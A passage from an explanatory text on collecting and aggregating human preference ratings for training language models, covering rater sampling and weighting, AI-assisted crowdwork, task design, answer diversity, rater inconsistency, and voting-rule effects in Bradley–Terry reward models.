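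The two sets of findings are compatible. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same item, across three datasets of offensive or unsafe text. Yet demographic information became useful when they averaged predictions over many raters, because averaging cancels out individual quirks but not group differences. If the quirks are independent and have variance σ², they contribute σ²/*n* to the variance of the average over *n* raters.

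Suppose two groups are equally large, and 55% of group A and 45% of group B call a comment offensive. Group membership explains only 1% of the variation in labels (0.05²/0.25), and two people from the same group agree just one percentage point more often than two people from different groups. Someone who guesses a person's label from their group will be wrong 45% of the time. But a developer who recruits only from group A will find that 55% of raters call the comment offensive, when the figure across both groups is 50%, and hiring more people from group A will not correct that error.

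When a developer chooses a panel for a general-purpose tool, the panel's average rating matters most, so a balanced sample is worth having even though demographics predict little about any one rater. The panel needs many people from each group because one member can't represent the rest. Recording raters' relevant beliefs also helps, as does recruiting more people from the targeted group for items that need their judgement, such as slurs against women. Some apparent differences between raters may also arise because the same person can answer differently on different days.

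### Correcting an unbalanced sample

If a sample is unbalanced but contains every important group, post-stratification can correct part of the problem. It gives each group the weight it has in the target population. Suppose 70% of a sample is under 35, compared with 40% of the population, and the raters say whether they approve of an answer:

| Age | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight per person | Approval |
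| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 35 | 70% | 40% | 0.57 | 80% |
| 35 and over | 30% | 60% | 2.00 | 50% |

The raw approval rate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%. Using the population's shares, it is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which equals 1 divided by the group's coverage ratio.

The correction makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on a few people. A common formula for the effective sample size is (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* is each person's weight. For the 1,000 raters in this example, the formula gives 700, so the weighted result is about as precise as one from 700 raters in the right proportions.

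Weighting cannot supply the views of people who are absent. If nobody over 75 took part, the developer can only assume that people over 75 would answer like others aged 35 and over. Some developers use AI models to imitate missing groups, which also requires assumptions. Very small groups are nearly as difficult. If a quarter of the target population were over 60, each of the 46 people over 60 in the US and German study would have to count about six times.

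Participants may also differ from others in their group. Older people who do online tasks for money are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age. If true approval among everyone aged 35 and over were 40% instead of 50%, the population figure would be 56%, but the weighted estimate would still be 62%. Weighting also cannot correct a badly worded question.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 people in the US and the UK compared 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in such samples. They designed the study partly as an alternative to Arena, whose voters are anonymous and select themselves. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same three or more messages to two unnamed models, and then picked the better model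 or called it a tie.

The researchers recruited from 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or politics. They then estimated an overall score for each model and an adjustment for each group, positive if the group liked the model more than average. The score for the whole population is

overall score + (1/√3) × (*a* + *e* + *p*),

where *a*, *e* and *p* are the model's average adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, weighted by each group's share in official population figures. A model that did well only with young people would gain less from their support if they were a small part of the population.

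Age made the largest difference. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Ranks can exaggerate small differences, though, because many of the lower-ranked models had almost the same score.

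The formula adds up separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so it cannot represent an opinion specific to, say, older conservatives. Maurer and colleagues found such a combined effect of age and ideology in hate speech ratings. Petrova and colleagues also did not weight by gender or education, and their results do not cover people outside the two countries.

### Raters who submit a chatbot's answers

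A balanced sample of raters is of little use if they let a chatbot answer for them, because the developer then records a model's preferences as if they were a person's. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) reports a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in surveys from after 2022 than in earlier ones, but estimates of how common the practice is vary widely.

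Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who copied questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small and the flags can be wrong, but 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people.

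Sehgal and colleagues had better evidence for Prolific. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers who used it at least weekly and matched them to the workers' 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT for a task at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and the rate did not rise over time. The share of submissions made with any AI help could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services whose records the researchers did not have. It could be lower for Prolific as a whole, since the study included only regular ChatGPT users.

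How much chatbots skew the data depends on the platform. Suppose human raters are evenly split between answers A and B, and chatbots always choose A. If chatbots make 1% of the choices, A will get 50.5% of the total. On Mechanical Turk, chatbots might make 84% of the choices if everyone flagged there let a chatbot choose, and A would then get 92%.

Researchers rarely catch workers using AI. They approved payment for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, and did so in all 60 payment decisions where the instructions had clearly prohibited AI. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended answers, but about half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, the kind that make up preference data. However, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate of AI assistance would have been 0.4%. Sehgal and colleagues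 therefore recommend that platforms combine signs of poor quality from all of a worker's tasks instead of checking each answer separately.

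## Writing the rating task and choosing the answers to compare

A balanced group of raters can still produce skewed data, because they can only express what the task allows. *The disciplinary soul of AI* (Ahmed, 2026) describes six raters in Bangladesh, three Hindu and three Muslim, who scored more than 4,000 posts about religious conflict for toxicity from 1 to 10. One post said that the hijab and peace do not go together and told readers to pick one and ban the other. A rater stopped at it because she recognised the kind of language that had come before real violence. But the software's questions were all literal, such as whether the post explicitly threatened anyone with bodily harm or attacked a named group for its race or religion. Under those rules, she had to give the post a 2 or a 3.

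Ahmed does not report how many posts raised this problem, and another reader might see this one as a crude opinion about policy. Either way, the dataset contains the rating the checklist led to instead of her own judgment of the post. Hiring more raters like her to use the same checklist would only add more 2s and 3s.

### What the instructions ask for

Raters may also interpret vague instructions differently. Some take "helpful" to mean informative, and others take it to mean comforting. "Harmful" is just as ambiguous, since one rater may consider whether a request is cruel and another whether a good answer to it would do damage. In a small survey, Ghafouri and colleagues specified the second meaning by asking whether an accurate and helpful response would be harmful in the real world.

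Instructions can also leave unclear whose judgement raters should give. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may apply the developer's standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. They may supply evidence about facts or what their community thinks. Or they may have some authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

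The wording of a question can push raters towards one of these roles. A rater may find a joke about priests harmless, believe that most people would find it offensive, and still think a chatbot should be free to tell it. She would answer yes to "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" but no if asked whether the system should be unable to produce it. If the question is which answer best fits company policy, her own opinion doesn't matter. An instruction simply to evaluate whether the joke is offensive fits all three roles, so raters have to guess which one is meant.

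Each role also needs its own quality checks. When raters apply company policy, a developer can compare their labels with those of its own staff and treat differences as mistakes. When raters represent the public, their disagreement may accurately reflect a divided public, and dismissing raters for disagreeing makes the data worse.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, published the full rating guide for Community Alignment, a preference dataset they built mostly at Meta. In the guide, they tell raters to rely "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and to ignore what the company or other people might value. They don't specify what makes an answer better, so one person may choose the shortest answer and another the warmest. For 44% of the comparisons, raters also explained their choice in their own words, which gives users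 of the data some idea of their reasons.

A checklist makes ratings easier to compare but leaves out whatever its author did not foresee. A developer could ask the specific questions first and then let raters use their own judgment to give an overall score. Posts that score low on the checklist but high overall, as the hijab post might have, would show what the checklist misses.

### Which answers people can choose

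Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model-written answers in preference datasets cover what people want. They used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and individual autonomy. The other runs from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and a say in public decisions.

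The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or for help talking to one's mother, and picked one of four answers. The researchers had selected three of the answers by hand. For most prompts, two of these were at opposite ends of one of the scales and the third was balanced. The fourth answer was the default from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

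On the first scale, a secular-rational choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0. Someone who picked two secular-rational answers, one balanced and one traditional would score (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or about 0.63. Scores varied widely within each of the five countries but little between them.

Next, 21 models answered the same prompts freely, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged where each answer stood relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' scores were in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. The researchers took the lowest model score on each scale and found that only 41% of the people scored at least that high on both.

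The other 59% do not necessarily dislike what models write, because people's scores leave out every case in which someone picked Llama's default answer. People picked the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four answers. The researchers excluded these picks because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that side an extra option. When they included them, scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in every country still scored on the survival side.

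The individual scores are also rough. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two scales, roughly seven each. Without the default picks, a typical American's score on one scale depends on about three choices. Some of the spread between people must therefore be chance, so the 41% is best read as a sign of a mismatch, not a precise measure of it.

The evidence about sets of answers doesn't depend on those scores. Developers typically show raters at most four answers, produced by running one model several times or several models once each. Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four this way and found that only 15% contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one, averaged over the models. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes word choice more random, did not reliably help. Different words can express the same values. When asked "I'm procrastinating, can we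 chat?", GPT-4o began all four of its answers with "Of course!" and then asked what was on the user's mind.

### Why nobody can learn a preference for a missing answer

Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If the model generates only secular answers, a devout rater will pick the best of them, and the dataset will record that she prefers that answer.

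A little algebra shows why better training cannot fix this. Let a rater's liking for an answer be *q* + *wt*. Here *q* covers qualities such as clarity, *t* is 1 for a religious answer and 0 for a secular one, and *w* is the weight she gives to religion. Her choice between answers A and B depends on the difference

(*q*(A) − *q*(B)) + *w*(*t*(A) − *t*(B)).

If both answers are secular, *t*(A) − *t*(B) is 0 and *w* has no effect on the choice. A devout rater and an atheist with the same taste in prose would make identical choices, so no method could use those choices to distinguish them. A developer could still learn about *w* from written explanations, or from other prompts where the answers differed in *t*. But if only 15% of sets contain a traditional answer, most of the money is spent on ratings that give no information about this preference.

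### Asking for different answers

To address this, Zhang and colleagues have one model write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%, although neither value appears in the instruction.

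Separate runs are an inefficient way to get uncommon answers. If each run has a 4% chance of giving a traditional answer, a set of four has a 1 − 0.96⁴ = 15% chance of containing one. Raising that chance to 60% would take 23 answers, far more than a rater could compare carefully. A model that writes all the answers in one run has the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them.

To test the effect on learning, the researchers took opening prompts from PRISM, the multi-country dataset described in the previous section, and paired them with three kinds of answer sets. GPT-4o played the part of a rater who always favours one value, such as tradition. They then trained Llama models on its choices and had GPT-4o compare the new answers with those of the original model. A win rate of 50% means that training made no difference. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B with direct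 preference optimization:

| Value that the simulated rater favours | Four separate answers from one model | PRISM's original answers, from 21 models | Deliberately varied answers from one model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Varied answers helped even with the values that models already favour, because a rater can only show a preference when the answers differ. They worked better than the original PRISM answers in 31 of 32 comparisons across four methods, two sizes of Llama and four values. The exception came when the researchers put ten examples of survival-oriented choices in the smaller Llama's prompt instead of training it.

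GPT-4o made the choices and judged the results, so this experiment measures what a method can learn from a set of answers. It doesn't show that people would be happier with the resulting models. It also covers only two scales, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker evidence for their remedy than for the problem.

Even with this remedy, the range of answers depends on the model that writes them, so a view that it never expresses will still be missing. The model may also use artificial phrases to signal variety. One Llama model adapted with varied answers opened a reply about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective", and the instructions for the final dataset prohibited such openings. One way to find missing views is to let people write their own answers. In an exploratory study with about 200 people per country, the researchers let participants describe a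 better answer if none of those on offer suited them.

Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. Each conversation started with three deliberately varied answers and one default answer, and later turns had four varied answers. At least ten people rated answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide on the same question.

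### When a rating expresses no opinion

Even when a question is clear and has a good range of answers, people with no opinion may rate them anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Survey researchers call such a response a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related.

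People can also make up a preference on the spot, based on whatever the question brings to mind. They choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate. The design of the rating task can also cause errors, since raters may misread the scale or have too little time to read carefully.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose several consistency tests. A developer can show a rater the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, or swap the order of the answers. The developer can also ask about several items that concern the same value and check whether the ratings are consistent. On a 100-point scale, a simple measure is the share of repeated items on which the two scores differ by no more than 15 points. These tests don't detect consistent differences in how raters interpret a word such as "helpful". Interviews can reveal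 these differences, and so can a statistical comparison of how different groups respond to the same items.

PRISM was not designed for such tests, but some participants rated the same or nearly the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of such ratings, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of those 136 pairs also had the same answer. In most of the others, the participant was judging different answers, so different scores may have been reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs. The same problem probably inflates this figure, since PRISM participants often rated several answers to one prompt.

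The strictest comparison leaves 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences made up on the spot, four as faults of the instrument and one as a real but unsettled view. One participant gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive.

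This classification relies on the researchers' judgement. They treated greetings as content nobody could have a real preference about, so they classified all inconsistent ratings of greetings as non-attitudes. PRISM participants also saw several answers to an opening message together, so a greeting's score may depend on the answers next to it. The 44 cases cannot show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency.

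They tested rewording with *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which Americans rated how harmful prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words:

| Request | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Raters whose two scores differ by more than 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
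| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

About the same share of raters were inconsistent on the reactor and the app. Individual changes cancelled out for the app, so the average hardly moved, but the second wording lowered the average for the reactor by 15 points, and adding more raters of the same kind would not correct that. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions also change how the same person labels. For example, a deadline might make a whole team more lenient at once.

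### Whether to remove inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms rater on each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

ratio = (variance of the person's scores within the theme) / (average variance of equally large random sets of that person's scores).

A ratio of 1 means that the person's scores within a theme vary as much as scores picked at random. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than those of the other half. The paper's summary wrongly presents this gap as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

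The summary also reports that filtering flips the majority label between harmful and not harmful on 18.6% of prompts. To get such figures, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and compared their majority label with that of raters drawn from the whole group. Using only consistent raters flipped the label on 17 prompts, and using only inconsistent raters flipped it on 11. The 18.6% may combine the two counts. If so, keeping only consistent raters changed about 11% of labels, which is still a lot for a step that a developer might treat as routine cleaning.

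The new labels may not be better. The ratio counts all variation within a theme as inconsistency, even when the prompts differ. Someone who gives every prompt about cruelty to animals a 90 has a ratio of 0, while someone who gives mild descriptions a 40 and graphic ones a 90 has a higher ratio, though the second person may have read more carefully. A filter based on this ratio could favour people who judge by topic.

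Varying answers can also reflect a real but weak preference. Suppose a rater prefers answer A to answer B in 75% of situations. If she compares them twice, independently, she makes the same choice with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so she contradicts herself 37.5% of the time. Yet a hundred such raters would give A about 75% of their votes, which accurately reflects their opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such choices can be reasonable, but object to it when raters have no preference or when their choice depends on something irrelevant, such as wording or order.

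Telling weak preferences from random answers takes many repeated items. A rater who chooses at random agrees with herself half the time, compared with 62.5% for the rater with a weak preference in this example. With 20 repeats, the standard error of the agreement rate is about 11 points, nearly as large as the gap between the two raters. It takes at least 64 repeats for the gap to reach two standard errors. A filter based on a handful of repeats would remove many people with mild opinions and keep those with strong ones.

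Removing inconsistent raters can therefore introduce a new selection bias. In PluriHarms, it would leave a stricter group to decide what counts as harmful. It would probably not remove many more people from one demographic group than another, since age, gender, race, education and politics hardly predicted inconsistency. But that analysis included only 97 raters and could have missed small effects.

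Other quality checks also affect who takes part. In Community Alignment's training phase, some tasks had only one relevant answer. A request for a school science essay, for example, came with one essay, a text about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Zhang and colleagues removed anyone who failed two such tests, which seems fair, since a person who picks the recipe has probably not read the question. But they also required written explanations in English, even from people who rated answers in Hindi or Portuguese, so that staff could audit the explanations. This excluded people who speak no English, and the researchers suspect it made people with less education harder to recruit.

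Repeating items costs little. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, five raters each label 2,000 items at $0.50 a label, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Each rater then has 100 repeats, enough to distinguish many weak preferences from random answers. The researchers also recommend an "unsure" option, with no penalty for using it. A developer can give inconsistent raters less weight instead of removing them, though this also shifts the result towards the views of consistent people. It is still unknown whether either approach produces a better reward model, so it makes sense to train one version with all the raters and another with the filter, then compare their scores on the prompts whose labels changed.

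## Combining ratings from people who disagree

Raters can disagree with one another even when each is perfectly consistent, but most training methods need one label per item or one score per answer. Developers therefore have to combine the ratings, and different ways of combining them can give different results.

### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine ratings is majority vote, which gives each item the label that most of its raters chose. For HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts, three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. On 42.6% of the disputed test posts, the raters differed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive. Majority vote gives a post with two votes for "offensive" and one for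 "hate speech" the same label as a post with three votes for "offensive".

Hiring more raters per item makes this loss worse. Suppose 30% of raters would call a certain kind of joke hateful. They form the majority on 22% of randomly chosen panels of three, so their view appears in some of the labels. On panels of 11, they form the majority only 8% of the time.

### What low agreement can mean

Researchers often report how well raters agree before they combine the labels. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two raters, corrects for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

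κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more raters, missing ratings and numerical scales.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose two raters agree on 86% of posts. If each calls half the posts toxic, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.72. If each calls 10% toxic, chance agreement is 82% and kappa drops to 0.22.

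A low kappa also doesn't show why people disagree. Suppose both labels are equally common and every rater mislabels a random fifth of the posts. Two raters then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of posts, and kappa is 0.36. If instead all the raters are careful but a fifth of them hold the opposite view on every post, the average agreement and kappa between two randomly chosen raters are the same. They would also be the same if the question were unclear and a fifth of the raters understood it in the opposite sense.

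Further checks can separate the causes of disagreement. Careless raters and people with no real opinion tend to contradict themselves when they see an item again. If the question was unclear, clearer wording should raise agreement. When people really disagree, they often form groups whose members agree with each other.

Raters' reasons also help explain why they disagree. HateXplain's raters highlighted the words that justified their label. On posts disputed between "hate speech" and "offensive", Muhumuza and colleagues found that the highlighted words overlapped about as much between raters who chose different labels (an average of 0.59 out of 1) as between raters who chose the same label (0.57). This suggests that the raters noticed the same words but had different thresholds for calling a post hate speech, although three raters per post are too few to rule out mistakes.

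High agreement can also be misleading. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, reports that poorly paid workers often give the answer they think the client wants because they fear losing pay.

### Weighting raters by reliability

When a question has a right answer, developers can improve on majority vote by giving accurate raters more weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the right answers and the raters' error rates together. *DAiSEE* (2016), a paper on a set of videos labelled for boredom and engagement, describes the steps. The software first guesses the correct label for each item from the raters' labels. It then estimates each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with those guesses, and uses the error rates to revise the guesses. It repeats these last two steps until it meets a stopping rule.

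In the simplest case, with two equally common labels and a rater who is right with probability *q* on both, the rater's vote gets the weight ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). The weight is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one rater at 90% can outvote five at 60%. A rater who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote for "toxic" counts as evidence that the post is not toxic.

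Dawid–Skene works well on factual tasks. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared it with majority vote in a simulation where each item had five labels and two of the twelve raters were adversarial. Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4% of the true labels, and majority vote recovered 87.3%.

On a question of values, however, the method can treat a minority view as error. If a fifth of the raters hold the opposite view on every post, the method takes the majority's view as the truth, estimates that the minority is always wrong, and so counts the minority's votes as evidence for the majority's view.

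In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated milder cases by dividing 150 raters into groups of 80% and 20% and varying the share of 500 items on which the groups disagreed. Majority vote, Dawid–Skene and a related method called MACE continued to recover the larger group's labels. They missed more of the smaller group's labels as the share of divisive items grew, which is unavoidable for any method that gives one label per item. MACE's estimates of how careful each rater was also had a correlation of only 0.58 with the true values, so a developer could dismiss good raters because they disagreed with the rest.

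Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested such scores on two real datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers. One had 123 people's ratings of harmful language, and the other had 207 Mechanical Turk workers' survey answers. The researchers ranked raters by MACE, by average kappa and by a third score, then removed the lowest scorers. On the survey, no cutoff classified spammers more accurately than keeping everyone. On the harmful-language data, MACE and kappa helped slightly, and worked best when they removed only 2–4% of raters.

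Most spammers' answers looked like everybody else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. A score based on agreement can therefore keep someone who always clicks "no" and remove a thoughtful person with unusual opinions. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters based on agreement scores.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring *a* to *b* is the logistic function of the difference:

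P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))).

If A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that raters will choose each 50% of the time. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The gap is the same whether 80% of people always prefer A and 20% always prefer B, or everyone slightly prefers A and chooses it 80% of the time, so the reward model can't distinguish disagreement among people from a weak preference they all share.

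If *w* is the weight that RLHF puts on the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*w r*) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With a gap of ln 4, this multiplies the odds of A over B by 4 to the power *w*:

| Weight on the reward, *w* | A's share if the starting model was evenly split | A's share if it already chose A 80% of the time |
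| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 80% | 94% |
| 2 | 94% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.98% |

When *w* is 1, an evenly split starting model ends up matching the raters' 80/20 split. If the starting model already had the same split, perhaps from web data, training counts the majority twice and raises its share to 94%. As *w* grows, the share approaches 100%. Without any penalty, even a 51/49 split among raters makes the model give the majority's answer every time, which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls preference collapse.

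Some developers take a majority vote on each comparison before they train the reward model. This turns an 80/20 split into 100/0, so the reward model's training data contain no record of the disagreement.

Pooling comparisons also favours people who rate a lot. Someone who makes 2,000 comparisons has 40 times the influence of someone who makes 50. The Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* suggest weighting people or groups equally instead, which gives noisier but less biased results. Developers can also apply post-stratification weights to comparisons.

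### How the majority's favourite can lose

With three or more answers, the Bradley–Terry model can rank the majority's favourite second. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A in 40% and C in 100%, for an average of 0.7. C beats A in 40% and never beats B, for an average of 0.2. The reward model ranks B above A because B has the higher average.

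The reason lies in how training fits the scores. Let P(*a*, *b*) be the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*, and let σ be the logistic function. Training minimises

−Σ P(*a*, *b*) ln σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), summed over all ordered pairs.

The derivative of the loss with respect to *r*(*a*) is the sum of σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) − P(*a*, *b*) over all other answers *b*. This derivative is zero at the minimum, so each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with the score, so ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by average win rate, a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The result assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give every answer any score.

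In the example, the best-fitting scores put B 0.31 above A, and A 1.24 above C. They match the averages but not the individual pairs:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
| A with C | 60% | 78% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested the same pattern with colours. They generated 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population in which 60% preferred blue, then red, then green, and 40% preferred red, then green, then blue. After RLHF on these comparisons, a small Gemma model named red as its favourite colour almost every time. When they left green out, the model switched to blue.

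### Whether this is a fault

Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that the majority's favourite can lose, and that an answer almost nobody wants can change the winner. But 40% of the raters rank A last, and none rank B last. If people value their first choice at 1, their second at *s* and their last at 0, the average value is 0.6 for A and 0.4 + 0.6*s* for B, so B is better on average whenever *s* is more than a third. An answer that everyone accepts may suit a tool that gives all its users the same advice. It is less suitable for poetry or humour, where the same rule can favour bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate.

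Comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but a few students miss information they badly need. Majority vote and Borda count both give this result. The researchers also proved that no method using only comparisons can always rank answers by their average value to people, even with unlimited data.

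It is harder to defend a result that depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose the data include four paraphrases of A, and raters are evenly split between them. B's average win rate falls to (4 × 0.4 + 1)/5 = 0.52, while each version of A gets (3 × 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/5 = 0.54, so A now wins. The raters' preferences have not changed, and the result depends on how many versions of A the language model happened to generate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that gives near-copies less weight, but a developer must first define how similar two answers have to be.

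Raters can also gain under Borda by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A falsely ranked C above B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and A would win. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, think this matters less when the number of possible answers is unlimited. They also doubt that every rule for elections applies to reward models, which have to score answers that no rater has seen.

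*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning (2026)* cites a proof that RLHF does follow the majority when each pair of answers has only one rater's label. An answer that wins all its recorded comparisons has a win rate of 1, so no other answer can have a higher one. But a single label is one person's opinion, and in the example it would favour B over A 40% of the time.

A further problem is that real reward models compute all their scores from the same parameters, so they can't adjust each score freely. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the lower-ranked answer.

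### Methods that keep disagreement

Several methods keep more of the information that a single label or score loses:

| Method | What it needs | What tests found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train on the share of raters who chose each label | Several raters per item | No significant accuracy gain on disputed HateXplain posts |
| Predict each rater separately | Many labels from each rater | Better on agreed HateXplain posts, worse on disputed ones |
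| Predict each group separately | Known groups, or enough labels to find them | Recovered most minority labels in a simulation |
| Predict the spread of scores | Ordinary comparisons | Fewer harmful answers preferred, if used cautiously |
| Use a different voting rule | Comparisons and a different training method | Followed the majority in the colour test |

For the HateXplain results, Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of the language model BERT. The version trained on majority labels was right on 80.1% of the posts raters agreed on and 57.9% of those they disagreed on. Training on the share of votes each label received gave almost the same figures. Predicting the labels of 106 raters separately and averaging the predictions gave 82.6% and 54.5%. The researchers conclude that the problem has to be solved during label collection, for instance with a graded scale of harm.

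Their test is hard for these methods, though, because it measures accuracy against a single label per post, so a model gets no credit for correctly predicting a two-to-one split. Averaging the raters' predictions also removes much of the disagreement again. The third version's one advantage was that it was less confident when it was wrong about whether a post was hateful or offensive. Its average confidence in those cases was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the majority-vote version, so a developer could more easily send its doubtful cases to a person.

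Modelling groups of raters requires fewer labels per person than modelling each rater separately. Ivey and colleagues' method, NUTMEG, estimates a correct label for each group and treats members' departures from it as carelessness. In their simulation, it recovered most of the smaller group's labels with only five ratings per item. The method requires each rater's group membership as input and assumes that careful members of a group never disagree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters by how often they agreed, and reports significantly better predictions than from majority vote or from modelling each rater.

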